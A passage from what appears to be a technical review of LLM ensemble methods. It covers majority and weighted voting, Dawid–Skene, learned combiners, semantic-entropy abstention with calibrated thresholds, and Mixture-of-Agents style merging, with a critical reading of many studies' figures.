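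The remaining gain can be expensive. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025), taking 20 samples from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on questions that require facts from several documents, or one more right answer out of 250. On mathematics problems, 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 98% to 99.6%, at about 15 times the cost. This cut errors by a factor of four or five, which could justify the cost where mistakes are serious. Loo used another model to pick the most consistent answer, so these results are only indirect evidence about counting votes.

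On hard questions, voting can raise average accuracy even when it makes a right answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each of 198 GPQA questions from two small models without a reasoning mode. Compared with a single sample, voting reduced the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. If 10% of samples are right and most of the others agree on a wrong answer, voting lowers the chance of a right answer from 10% to almost zero. If 60% are right, voting raises that chance from 60% to nearly 100%. Weak models have many questions of the first kind, but large gains on a few other questions can outweigh the small losses on these.

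Shen and Yao brought in three other models only when the first model's answer changed between an intermediate point in its reasoning and the end, which happened on about 17% of questions. The other models answered without seeing either of the first model's answers. For Qwen3-8B, the method raised average accuracy on seven tests from 72.5% to about 75% and used 2.6 times as many tokens.

Shen and Yao also tried replacing the three outside models with three fresh samples of Qwen3-8B. On 26 disputed questions from one test, the outside models' answers led to 14 right decisions and the fresh samples to five. On another test, with 43 disputed questions, the difference was only two right decisions. The outside models included Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which are much larger than Qwen3-8B, so some of the advantage probably came from using stronger models rather than more diverse ones.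 Adding two more outside models did not help on any of the three tests where they tried it.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Voting across many different models can also fail to beat the best of them. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 90.5%. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 also beat the vote, which did better than the other eleven models and the 15-model average of 74.6%.

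Manrique and colleagues attribute the failure to shared errors. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Both figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Fifteen models guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵), so the 98.4% does not show that the group "knew" the answers. The 87% has no chance level to compare it with, and a question that only one model missed counts as complete agreement.

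The members' accuracies are better evidence. If models this accurate made independent errors, more than half would be right on about 98% of questions, even though the two weakest were right less than 60% of the time. Weak members alone cannot explain a score of 84.3%, so the models must often have failed on the same questions.

Widely shared failures account for more than half of the vote's 48 errors, and weak members could have contributed to most of the rest. On 27 of the 48 questions, no more than three models were right. At least twelve wrong votes were spread over three options, so some wrong option received at least four and the right answer could not win. On the remaining 21, at least four models were right but were outvoted, and a panel without the weaker members might have done better. Recovering all 21 would have given the vote 278 right answers, compared with Gemini's 276. A vote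 among only the four or five strongest models would help to separate the two causes, but the published analysis covers only the full panel.

Flaws in the test caused some of the shared failures. Several of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models had not received. One concerned a court ruling from late 2024, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Manrique and colleagues conclude that no rule could recover the right answers without labelled data. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because the only rule they report is a plain majority vote.

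### Giving better members more weight

A weighted vote reduces the damage from weak members by counting some votes more than others. For yes-or-no questions with independent errors, the best weight for a member that is right with probability *p* is

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

If three members are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time, a plain majority is right 86.8% of the time, less than the best member alone. In a weighted vote, their weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85, so the strongest member outvotes the other two together and the ensemble always gives its answer. If the strongest is right only 80% of the time, its weight is 1.39, and the other two can outvote it when they agree. The weighted vote then gives the same result as a plain majority, which is right 82.6% of the time.

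These weights correct only for differences in strength and assume that members' errors are independent. That may be why they help so little in practice. In Kohli's panel, for example, weighting added 0.2 points. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also uses information about how members' answers relate to one another, and reports better results than a plain vote on two benchmarks.

Another option is to weight each answer by the model's confidence in it, such as the probability it assigned to the answer's tokens. Althoubi tested seven such methods, including a learned combination of six signals, on eight models and five tests. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement over a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right only 56% of the time. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability on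 the answer token was associated with a right answer when reasoning was off but with a wrong one when it was on.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Weighting members by accuracy normally requires labelled questions. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the members' error rates from their answers alone. It estimates separate rates for different kinds of error, so it can distinguish a member that answers "yes" too often from one that answers "no" too often.

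Suppose three members judge whether a source document supports each of 20 claims:

| Claims | Member A | Member B | Member C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no |
| 2 | no | no | no | no |
| 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |

The calculation starts with the majority vote and then alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes for language models.

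1. Take the majority answers as provisionally correct, which makes ten claims supported and ten unsupported.
2. Estimate each member's error rates. Member A said "no" to one of the ten supported claims and never said "yes" to an unsupported one. Members B and C accepted every supported claim, but each also accepted four of the ten unsupported ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is supported. For the claim in the last row, the "supported" case has a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.05. The "unsupported" case has a weight of 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08. The probability that the claim is supported is therefore 0.05 / 0.13, or 38%.
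4. Estimate the error rates again, counting this claim as 38% supported and 62% unsupported, and repeat until the numbers settle.

Over the next three rounds, the probability falls to 16%, 7% and 3%, then approaches zero. The method overrules the majority on this claim because B and C accept so many unsupported claims that they would sometimes both accept the same one by chance.

The multiplication in step 3 assumes that members err independently given the right answer. If B and C still each accepted five unsupported claims, but the same five, the table would have nine claims with three "yes" votes, five that only A rejects, and six that everyone rejects. The method would estimate that B and C make no errors and that A wrongly rejects 5 of 14 supported claims. It would rate A, the only reliable member, as the worst, and no one could detect the mistake from the answers alone.

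*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated groups of three to seven annotators, some of them adversarial, and found Dawid–Skene six to seven points more accurate than a majority vote. Without the adversarial annotators, the advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points. The simulated votes were independent, so the gain may be much smaller for language models with shared errors. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses a majority vote for its eleven models, citing earlier studies in which majority voting did better than Dawid–Skene with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. Dawid–Skene also needs a fixed list of possible answers, as *Best-of-∞* (2025) points out, so it suits labels better than open questions.

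### Learned combiners

With enough labelled questions, a builder can train a separate program to predict which answer is right. Besides the votes, the program can use information such as the type of question, the members' past accuracy and the similarity of their explanations.

In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) built such a "consensus engine" for the open models Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. It groups the replies by similarity and scores the quality of their reasoning with another call to Mistral. It also uses each model's confidence and its accuracy on the training questions. The best version links similar replies in a network and estimates the probability that each reply is right. Kallem trained it on about 800 questions from each of four benchmarks and tested it on 200 more from each.

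| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 52.2% |
| Five samples of Llama-3-8B, with a vote | 54.6% |
| Best single model for each benchmark | 55.6% |
| Consensus engine | 60.3% |

The engine was 4.6 points ahead of the best single model and 8.1 ahead of the majority vote. Simple logistic regression on the same information averaged about 58%, so much of this gain did not require a complicated design. Agreement between the replies was the most useful information. Without it, another version of the engine fell from 59.1% to 54.0%, below the best single model.

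The evidence for these gains is weak, however. On the HellaSwag benchmark, the lead over the best single model was 2.8 points, or five to six questions out of 200. Kallem reports this lead as statistically significant, but that would require the engine to have missed almost none of the questions that the single model got right. Kallem also describes taking 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817. Two of the case studies describe a pair of models overruling a larger group, which is impossible with three models. The result needs independent replication before anyone relies on the size of the gain.

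Learned combiners also did better in a larger experiment, though they may need a lot of data. *RAL2M* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a customer service system that may send only answers people have already approved. Five open models judged whether a retrieved answer fitted the user's question. The majority vote was right 60.2% of the time and a weighted vote 59.6%. A learned combiner that estimated each model's reliability for the particular question, and allowed for dependence between models, was right 70.7% of the time. It accepted 13.9% of the unsuitable answers, compared with 49.2% for the majority vote.

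When Hong and colleagues trained the combiner on only 5,756 questions, it was right 56.5% of the time, worse than the majority vote. It overtook the vote at between about 17,000 and 29,000 training questions. They expect a system for a single subject to need far fewer. The combiner also received a numerical representation of each question, so part of its advantage may have come from recognising questions that tend to have no suitable answer. A builder with only a few hundred labelled questions would do better to use them for choosing members.

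### Combining next-word probabilities

An ensemble can combine models while they write, instead of voting on finished answers. At each step, software averages the models' probabilities for the next token, picks one token and adds it to a shared text, from which all the models continue. If one model gives "Paris" 60% and "Lyon" 40%, and another gives them 30% and 70%, the averages are 45% and 55%, so "Lyon" is the more likely choice. A vote between their first choices would be a tie. This method also works for long texts, because the models write a single text and there are no separate answers to match.

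The method needs each model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, which most commercial services do not provide. The service that Bahuguna used returned only about five candidates per token. The software must also translate between vocabularies, because models divide words into tokens differently. *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models were writing "epinephrine". The software matched one model's token "rine" to the other's token for a space followed by "r", and the ensemble produced a broken word.

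Zeng and colleagues tested four ways of matching vocabularies on six benchmarks. With all four, adding a third model to the best two lowered the average score. They then gave less weight to tokens on which a model was far from the group average, and to models that were uncertain or differed from the others. This raised the three-model averages from 59.1–65.2 to 65.5–65.8. Using the best single model for each benchmark would have averaged 65.3, so the corrected ensembles were at most half a point ahead. Because the correction favours agreement, it is also more likely to suppress a model that is right when the others share an error.

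## Using disagreement to flag or withhold answers

A vote always returns an answer, even when the members barely agree. But widely differing answers can be a sign that the answer is unreliable, as with the scattered guesses about Kalai's birthday. A system can measure how much the answers differ and abstain when they differ too much, either by withholding the answer or passing the question to a person.

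### Semantic entropy

The usual measure of spread is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) set out the standard procedure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

1. Put the question to the model several times, typically ten, at a temperature high enough for its answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model can check. "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
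3. Compute the entropy of the groups.
4. Abstain if the entropy is above a threshold.

If pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, then

entropy = −Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ)

The entropy is 0 when every answer means the same thing. With ten answers, it is 0.33 for a split of nine to one, 0.69 for five to five, and 2.30 when all ten differ in meaning. The original formula weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. Simply counting the answers with each meaning worked about as well, so the method also works with commercial models that return only text.

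To test such a score, researchers usually report its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation of right and wrong answers gives 1. Suppose two right answers have entropies of 0 and 0.33, and two wrong ones have entropies of 0 and 0.69. The wrong answer at 0.69 is above both right ones, which counts as 2. The wrong answer at 0 ties with one right answer and is below the other, which counts as 0.5. The total is 2.5 out of 4 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.625.

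Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues' method averaged an AUROC of 0.790. The best alternative, which asks the model whether its own answer is true, reached 0.698. The researchers claim to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and not consistent errors. Grouping errors can also cause false alarms. In one case, the method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and flagged a correct date.

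The models in that study are now old, and results on newer ones are much weaker. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested the method on seven datasets and found AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.62 for GPT-5.4. Depending on the dataset, 39% to 99% of the questions with hallucinated answers had all their samples in one group, so their entropy was 0.

The grouping method may explain some of this. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, and a date with the wrong year has nearly the same embedding as the right date. A variant that uses the degree of similarity instead of groups raised the AUROC for GPT-5.4 from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on handwritten cheques. But *BEACON* (2026) used a model trained to recognise implication, which is closer to the original method, and still measured only 0.595 for semantic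 entropy alone. Combining semantic entropy with other signals, such as whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded, gave 0.812.

Token probabilities can help where a service provides them. On finance and law questions, a score based on them reached 0.72 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.51 for semantic entropy. They also miss errors. When all the samples fell into one group, 21% to 56% of the hallucinated cases looked more certain than the typical case without hallucination.

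### Pooling answers from several models

Another model may break up a consistent error. Suppose one model dates a treaty to 14 May ten times out of ten, and the date is wrong. The entropy is 0, so no threshold would flag it. A second model gives 4 May nine times and 14 May once. The pool is now 11 to 9, and its entropy is

−(0.55 × ln 0.55 + 0.45 × ln 0.45) = 0.33 + 0.36 = 0.69

which is almost the maximum for two groups. A majority vote would still return 14 May, but a threshold of 0.5 would withhold it. The second model does not even have to be right, as long as its answer is different. If it also repeated 14 May, the entropy would stay at 0.

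Till and colleagues tested this pooling, which they call consortium voting and consortium entropy, on 11 tasks ranging from school mathematics to virology. They drew teams from 15 models, mostly open, with up to 141 billion parameters where the size is public. Each team had 40 samples per question, divided equally among its members. Each member also answered alone with all 40 samples, and the researchers compared the team with whichever member did best, a demanding baseline.

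They also scored every model on separate questions to choose teams by strength. "Strong" teams averaged at least 70 out of 100, and "well-matched" teams had members whose scores had a standard deviation of at most 5 points. The changes below are relative to the best member's score, so a 1.8% rise would bring an AUROC of 0.750 to about 0.764.

| Teams | Number | Change in accuracy | Change in AUROC | Teams with higher AUROC than best member |
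|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and well matched | 586 | +1.3% | +1.8% | 92% |
| Strong | 1,580 | +1.4% | +1.2% | 81% |
| Well matched | 928 | +1.2% | +0.9% | 68% |
| Random | 1,000 | +0.2% | −4.0% | 8% |

Team composition matters more for detecting errors than for voting. Weak members often disagree with correct answers, which raises the entropy and causes false alarms. Even so, when random teams agreed almost unanimously, their answers were usually more reliable than any single member's most consistent answers.

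Till and colleagues also measured how much a user would gain from abstention. They sorted the questions by entropy and calculated accuracy on the 10% with the most consistent answers, then the top 20%, and so on. Plotting accuracy against the share of questions answered gives an abstention curve, and a higher curve is better. The area under the curve was 2.75% larger for the strong, well-matched teams than for their best members, and all 586 teams had a larger area than their best member. This partly repeats the first result, since a more accurate team's curve starts higher.

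The gains over the median member were larger, at 3.7% in accuracy and 5.6% in AUROC. Someone who cannot identify the best model should expect gains closer to these. But the 586 teams share members and questions, so they are far from independent tests. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, while Farquhar's team used 1. A lower temperature makes a model repeat itself more, which may have put the single models at a disadvantage. All the models are much weaker than today's best.

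In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with less computation. They compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five small models, and scored each question by how much the first model's answers differed in meaning from the others'. Average AUROC rose on all ten tasks, by up to 0.15. In a separate test on SimpleQA, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other models' answers were most informative when the first model's own answers hardly varied, which is where semantic entropy fails.

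The effect on accuracy was smaller. When the system answered only the 80% of questions on which its outputs were most consistent, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, but fell from 75.0% to 73.0% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Disagreement is also a poor sign of error in summaries and other tasks with many good answers, because two sound summaries may have little in common.

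### High agreement on wrong answers

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined how well agreement measures confidence. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1, for a total of 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA and the AIME mathematics competition. The correlation between a model's agreement with itself and the correctness of its majority answer was always positive, but only 0.20 to 0.59.

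Withholding answers when samples disagreed would have helped least with GPT-4.1, the largest and most consistent model. At least 80% of its samples agreed on 77% of GPQA questions, but the majority answer to those questions was wrong 48% of the time. The error rate on all questions was 52%, so withholding answers to the other 23% would have lowered it by only four percentage points. With the mid-sized GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step, the same rule would have reduced the error rate from 42% to 28%, but the model would have answered only 59% of the questions.

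The largest model is not reliably the worst, however. On GPQA, the correlation was almost as low for the smallest model (0.21) as for the largest (0.20). GPT-4.1 is also an old model without a reasoning mode. Ding repeated the GPQA test with newer Claude models, using 48 questions and ten samples of each. Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, while the smaller Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. The larger model did worse again, but a few questions could change that result.

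Some of the agreement between samples on multiple-choice questions came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of 48 questions. Shuffling the options for each sample should make the samples disagree when the answer depends on their order.

Sending low-agreement questions to a larger model did not help either. The best such arrangement answered 36% of GPQA questions correctly, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1 mini was used for every question. Agreement was more useful for saving money. A rule that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples without making more errors.

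Agreement between models from different companies can also mislead. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 excerpts from 100 mathematics tutoring sessions and asked why each student had gone wrong. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.755 to 0.781 between pairs of models but only 0.524 to 0.597 between each model and the human labels. The models' majority vote scored 0.568 against the human labels, below the best single model.

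People also found the task hard. The two human raters began with a kappa of 0.588 and had to discuss 29 of the 100 excerpts to settle on labels. So each model was about as close to the final labels as the raters had first been to each other. The procedure may also have raised the agreement between models, since they all received the same 17 worked examples and each model's label was a vote over three runs.

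Whatever the right label was, the models' most common mistake was to diagnose a gap in the student's understanding of the concept. The human raters judged that 21 excerpts contained too little information for a diagnosis, but each model labeled only nine or ten that way. In one excerpt, the recording cut off a student in the middle of a correct calculation, and all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. Because the models agreed, a rule that withholds answers when they disagree would have let that diagnosis through.

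*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports the same high agreement and low correctness for models that decide which research papers a review should include. But when models agree with one another and disagree with people, the people are sometimes wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two models agreed with each other but not with the human label on about 9% of the summaries they checked for hallucinations. Two people then re-examined a sample of these summaries, and their new labels removed much of the disagreement.

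### Accepting only unanimous answers

The strictest rule, unanimity, accepts an answer only when every member gives it. In the jury theorem example, where three independent members are each right 80% of the time on two-option questions, all three are right on 51.2% of questions and wrong on 0.8%. Under unanimity, the group therefore answers 52% of questions and is right on 98.5% of those.

Shared errors affect both the share of questions answered and the accuracy of those answers. Suppose that all three members fail together on one question in ten, and that their errors on the rest are independent, with each member still right 80% of the time overall. All three are then right on 63.2% of questions and wrong on 10.1%. A rule that answers only when the members are unanimous answers 73% of questions, but only 86% of those answers are right. High coverage therefore does not show that the rule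 is working well.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports figures for four models from different families under a looser rule that requires only three of them to agree.

| Test | Accuracy on all questions | Unanimous: coverage | Unanimous: accuracy | Three of four: coverage | Three of four: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
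| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 71.8% | 88.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |

These are all mathematics tests, where wrong answers can take many different values. On the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% and 70.2% of the time. Four models can more easily agree on a wrong answer when there are few options. The perfect score on AIME comes from only ten questions, too few to be very confident in it.

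*Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation* (Naik, 2024), an early study of unanimity, is also limited by its small sample. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 78 multiple-choice questions for India's civil service examination, and experts judged 57 (73.1%) correct. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B then answered each question separately, and the system accepted a question only if all three chose the same option. It accepted 45 questions, of which 43 were correct, giving a precision (the share of accepted items that are correct) of 95.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 85.2% to 98.8%.

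The system therefore withheld 33 questions. Since 57 were correct, 14 of the 33 must have been correct and 19 faulty. (Naik's table of outcomes swaps these two numbers.) Requiring only two of the three models to agree gave a precision of 86.9%. The third model may not have been worth adding. The reported scores imply that two models, when both had to agree, accepted 49 questions, 46 of them correct, so adding the third removed one faulty question and three good ones. Claude also helped to check questions it had written itself, so its independence as a checker is doubtful.

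*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a larger test, in which three models judged whether proofs were correct. Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority raised precision from 0.744 to 0.855 but lowered recall, the share of correct proofs that passed, from 0.912 to 0.777. On 600 new cases, unanimity again had higher precision, at 0.861 compared with 0.776. The researchers had also predicted that unanimity would be the best rule overall, but it only tied with the others.

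Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on which mistake is worse. For a literature review, missing a relevant paper may be worse than reading an irrelevant one. One earlier screening system kept a paper if any of its models would include it.

### Setting a threshold and reporting it

The threshold should come from graded questions, because an entropy of 0.5 has no fixed meaning. The following procedure resembles the one in *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026).

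1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate among answered questions, such as 10%.
2. Run the ensemble on a sample of real questions and have people grade the answers.
3. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted answers and the wrong ones among them.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. The standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound. At 95% confidence, this is the error rate at which so few mistakes, or fewer, would occur only 5% of the time.
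5. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the limit, take the one that answers the most questions. If none qualifies, abstain on everything.
6. Fix the threshold and test it on graded questions that played no part in choosing it.

Suppose an ensemble answers 200 graded questions and gets 30 wrong.

| Accept if entropy is | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
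| 0 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| at most 0.5 | 120 | 6 | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| at most 1.0 | 160 | 14 | 8.8% | 13.3% |

The procedure selects a threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 1.0 also has an observed error below 10%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 10%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) points out that very strict thresholds are hard to verify because the uncertainty depends on how many answers the system accepts. On AIME, for example, the system accepted ten answers and made no mistakes, but the upper bound on its error rate is still 26%.

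Trying several thresholds on the same sample makes it more likely that one passes by luck. A strict correction for three thresholds divides the 5% by three, so each bound must hold with 98.3% confidence. Only the threshold of 0 would then pass, and coverage would fall from 60% to 40%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for a fixed list of thresholds. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) also derives a correction but leaves it out of its main experiments, because the uncorrected choice kept errors within the limit in practice. Testing on the fresh questions in step 6 checks the chosen threshold directly, with or without the correction.

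The bound applies only if future questions resemble the graded ones and the system stays the same. In tests by Pawar and colleagues, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 improved detection on HotpotQA but made it worse than chance on a set of ambiguous questions. A new model, temperature or number of samples therefore needs a new threshold.

Any report of the result should give both accuracy and coverage, since a system can reach almost any accuracy by answering only the easiest questions. In the example, the ensemble is 95% accurate at 60% coverage. Of every 100 questions, it answers 57 correctly and 3 incorrectly and withholds 40. It would have answered 28 of those 40 correctly, so more than two thirds of the questions it passes to a person did not need human review. The best single model should be tested the same way, using the entropy of its own repeated samples to decide which answers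 to withhold. Comparing it with the ensemble at equal coverage then shows whether the other members reduce errors.

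## Merging long answers with another model

Voting and measuring disagreement both require software to check whether two answers match. This is easy for a multiple-choice letter but not for a ten-page report. Three models asked for a briefing on the same drug will write three different texts, each with dozens of claims, so each text would get only one vote.

A developer could split the answers into claims and vote on each one. But a model may omit a true claim to save space, so an omission shouldn't count as a vote against the claim. The parts of a long answer also depend on one another. Suppose three drafts of a maintenance plan share a budget that covers two repairs of equal cost. The first draft chooses the roof and the boiler, the second the boiler and the windows, and the third the roof and the windows. Each repair appears in two of the three drafts, so voting on them separately would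 approve all three and exceed the budget by half.

A consolidator, the model that merges the drafts into one text, can keep the parts consistent and explain disagreements. But it is also a language model and can add errors.

### The consolidation procedure

A careful version has six steps.

1. Give several members the same task and sources, and have each write a draft without seeing the others.
2. Break the drafts into single claims, and record which drafts make each one.
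3. List the claims that all the drafts make, the claims on which they conflict, and the claims that only one draft makes.
4. Check conflicts and lone claims against the sources. If the sources do not settle a conflict, record both versions.
5. Write the final text from this list.
6. Keep the drafts, the list and the final text together, so that a person can trace any sentence back to its origin.

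For a report on a bridge, part of the list might look like this:

| Claim | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of opening | 1932 | 1932 | 1932 | Keep, but look it up if the date matters |
| Cost of repairs | £4.2m | £4.2m | £2.4m | Look it up, since two drafts may share an error |
| Closed to lorries | not mentioned | not mentioned | since 2019 | Look it up, and keep it if a source supports it |

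Many systems use direct merging, in which the consolidator writes the final text straight from the drafts. Other systems have a model choose one draft and discard the rest.

### Mixture-of-Agents and Self-MoA

Direct merging became popular through Mixture-of-Agents (MoA), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Several models answer a question, and an "aggregator" combines their answers into one. The process can run for several rounds. Early work on the method stressed the value of using different models.

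Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the models need to differ at all. Their alternative, Self-MoA, uses the same merging prompt on repeated samples from the best single model. They first tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge based on GPT-4 compares each answer with one by GPT-4, and win rates are adjusted for length. Six open models had win rates between 25.4% and 53.1% on their own. With the same aggregator, merging answers from all six reached 59.1%, while merging six samples from the strongest, WizardLM-2-8x22B, reached 65.7%.

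AlpacaEval measures which answers a judge prefers, and those answers may not be true. The researchers therefore also tried three small models with different specialities on tests that have right answers. A general-purpose model, Qwen2-7B, merged their answers.

| Test | Best single model | Best of 13 mixtures | Self-MoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
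| MATH (competition problems) | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |

On MATH, every merged version did worse than the mathematics specialist alone. Qwen2-7B solves only 54% of these problems, so it probably evaluated the specialist's solutions poorly. When the specialist merged its own samples, it scored 69.8%, almost the same as without merging.

Self-MoA also has an advantage in the table because it uses the best model for each test, whereas a builder may not know in advance what kind of question is coming. When Li and colleagues used the same members for all three tests and averaged the scores, the best mixture scored 60.0% and six samples of the best all-round model scored 59.7%. Only two of the 13 mixtures scored higher than the six samples.

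Differences between the drafts help if the drafts are equally good. Across about 70 sets of drafts per test, the researchers estimated how the drafts' average accuracy and variety affected the merged answer. An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy added between 2.6 and 4.7 points, and the same increase in variety added between 1.4 and 2.8. In another test, they added a second model after merging 30 samples of Qwen2-7B. A model of similar strength raised accuracy by about two points, and one five points weaker lowered it by more than one and a half.

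Self-MoA, like a vote over repeated samples, is unlikely to correct errors that a model makes consistently, and a judge that compares answers by general quality may not detect them.

### Choosing one draft

Choosing one draft avoids the risk of spoiling it, but keeps all its errors and loses anything that only the other drafts contained. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, compared choosing with direct merging on 42 tasks, from debugging code to summarising legal opinions. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a draft. Either a panel of three other models picked the best draft, or Claude Sonnet merged all three in a single round. The panel then compared each result with a single answer from Claude Opus. With a tie counted as half a win, the chosen drafts had a win rate of 0.810 and the merged texts 0.179, where 0.5 means equal to Opus alone.

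The gap is partly circular, because the judges that picked the drafts also scored them. When two other models scored the same texts, the win rates were 0.611 and 0.312. Choosing was still clearly ahead, although one judge called half of its comparisons ties and the other called three quarters of them ties. No people rated the texts. The merging setup may also have been weak, since Sonnet belongs to a less capable tier than Opus, and the MATH results suggest that a weak consolidator can waste good drafts.

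The same paper gives a simple condition for when choosing among different models pays. Let *M* be the average quality of the drafts, *O* the average quality of the best draft for each task, and *B* the quality of the best single model. A judge that captures a share *s* of the gap between *M* and *O* delivers a quality of M + s × (O − M). This is better than the best single model only if

s > (B − M) / (O − M)

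If the drafts average 60 points, the best model averages 70, and the best draft for each task averages 78, the judge has to capture more than 10/18, or 56%, of the gap between the average draft and the best draft to beat the best model. Maryanskyy and colleagues estimated a similar threshold of 57% from a pilot with eight tasks. A judge that does only a little better than picking at random would therefore make the system worse than its best model.

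### Consolidation aimed at hallucination and bias

Bandara, Hewa and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning*, proposed consolidating model outputs to reduce hallucination and bias in agents. Several models answer the same prompt separately. A reasoning model then compares their outputs, removes speculative claims, resolves conflicts and writes the final version. The system keeps every draft, so an auditor can see where the models disagreed.

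The paper describes five uses: writing news podcasts, interpreting recordings of a muscle reflex, grading gum inflammation from photographs, diagnosing psychiatric disorders from conversations, and classifying radio signals. It states that the podcast system "substantially reduces hallucinated statements" compared with single models, and claims better robustness for the others. But it gives no error rates for the merged outputs or the single models in any of the five uses. The evidence consists of the prompts and sample outputs. The gum and psychiatric examples also include a human reference label, so one case of each can be checked. In the psychiatric case, two of the three models had already named the right disorder, so a majority vote would have given the same answer. The paper offers a useful design but does not show that it reduces hallucination or bias.

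The podcast example suggests how merging could introduce bias. Gemini, an OpenAI model and Llama each wrote a script about a federal immigration operation in Charlotte, North Carolina. Llama's script included immigration advocates' criticism of the operation over potential racial profiling and human rights violations. The merged script left this out and kept only local officials' complaint that the operation was causing "unnecessary fear and uncertainty".

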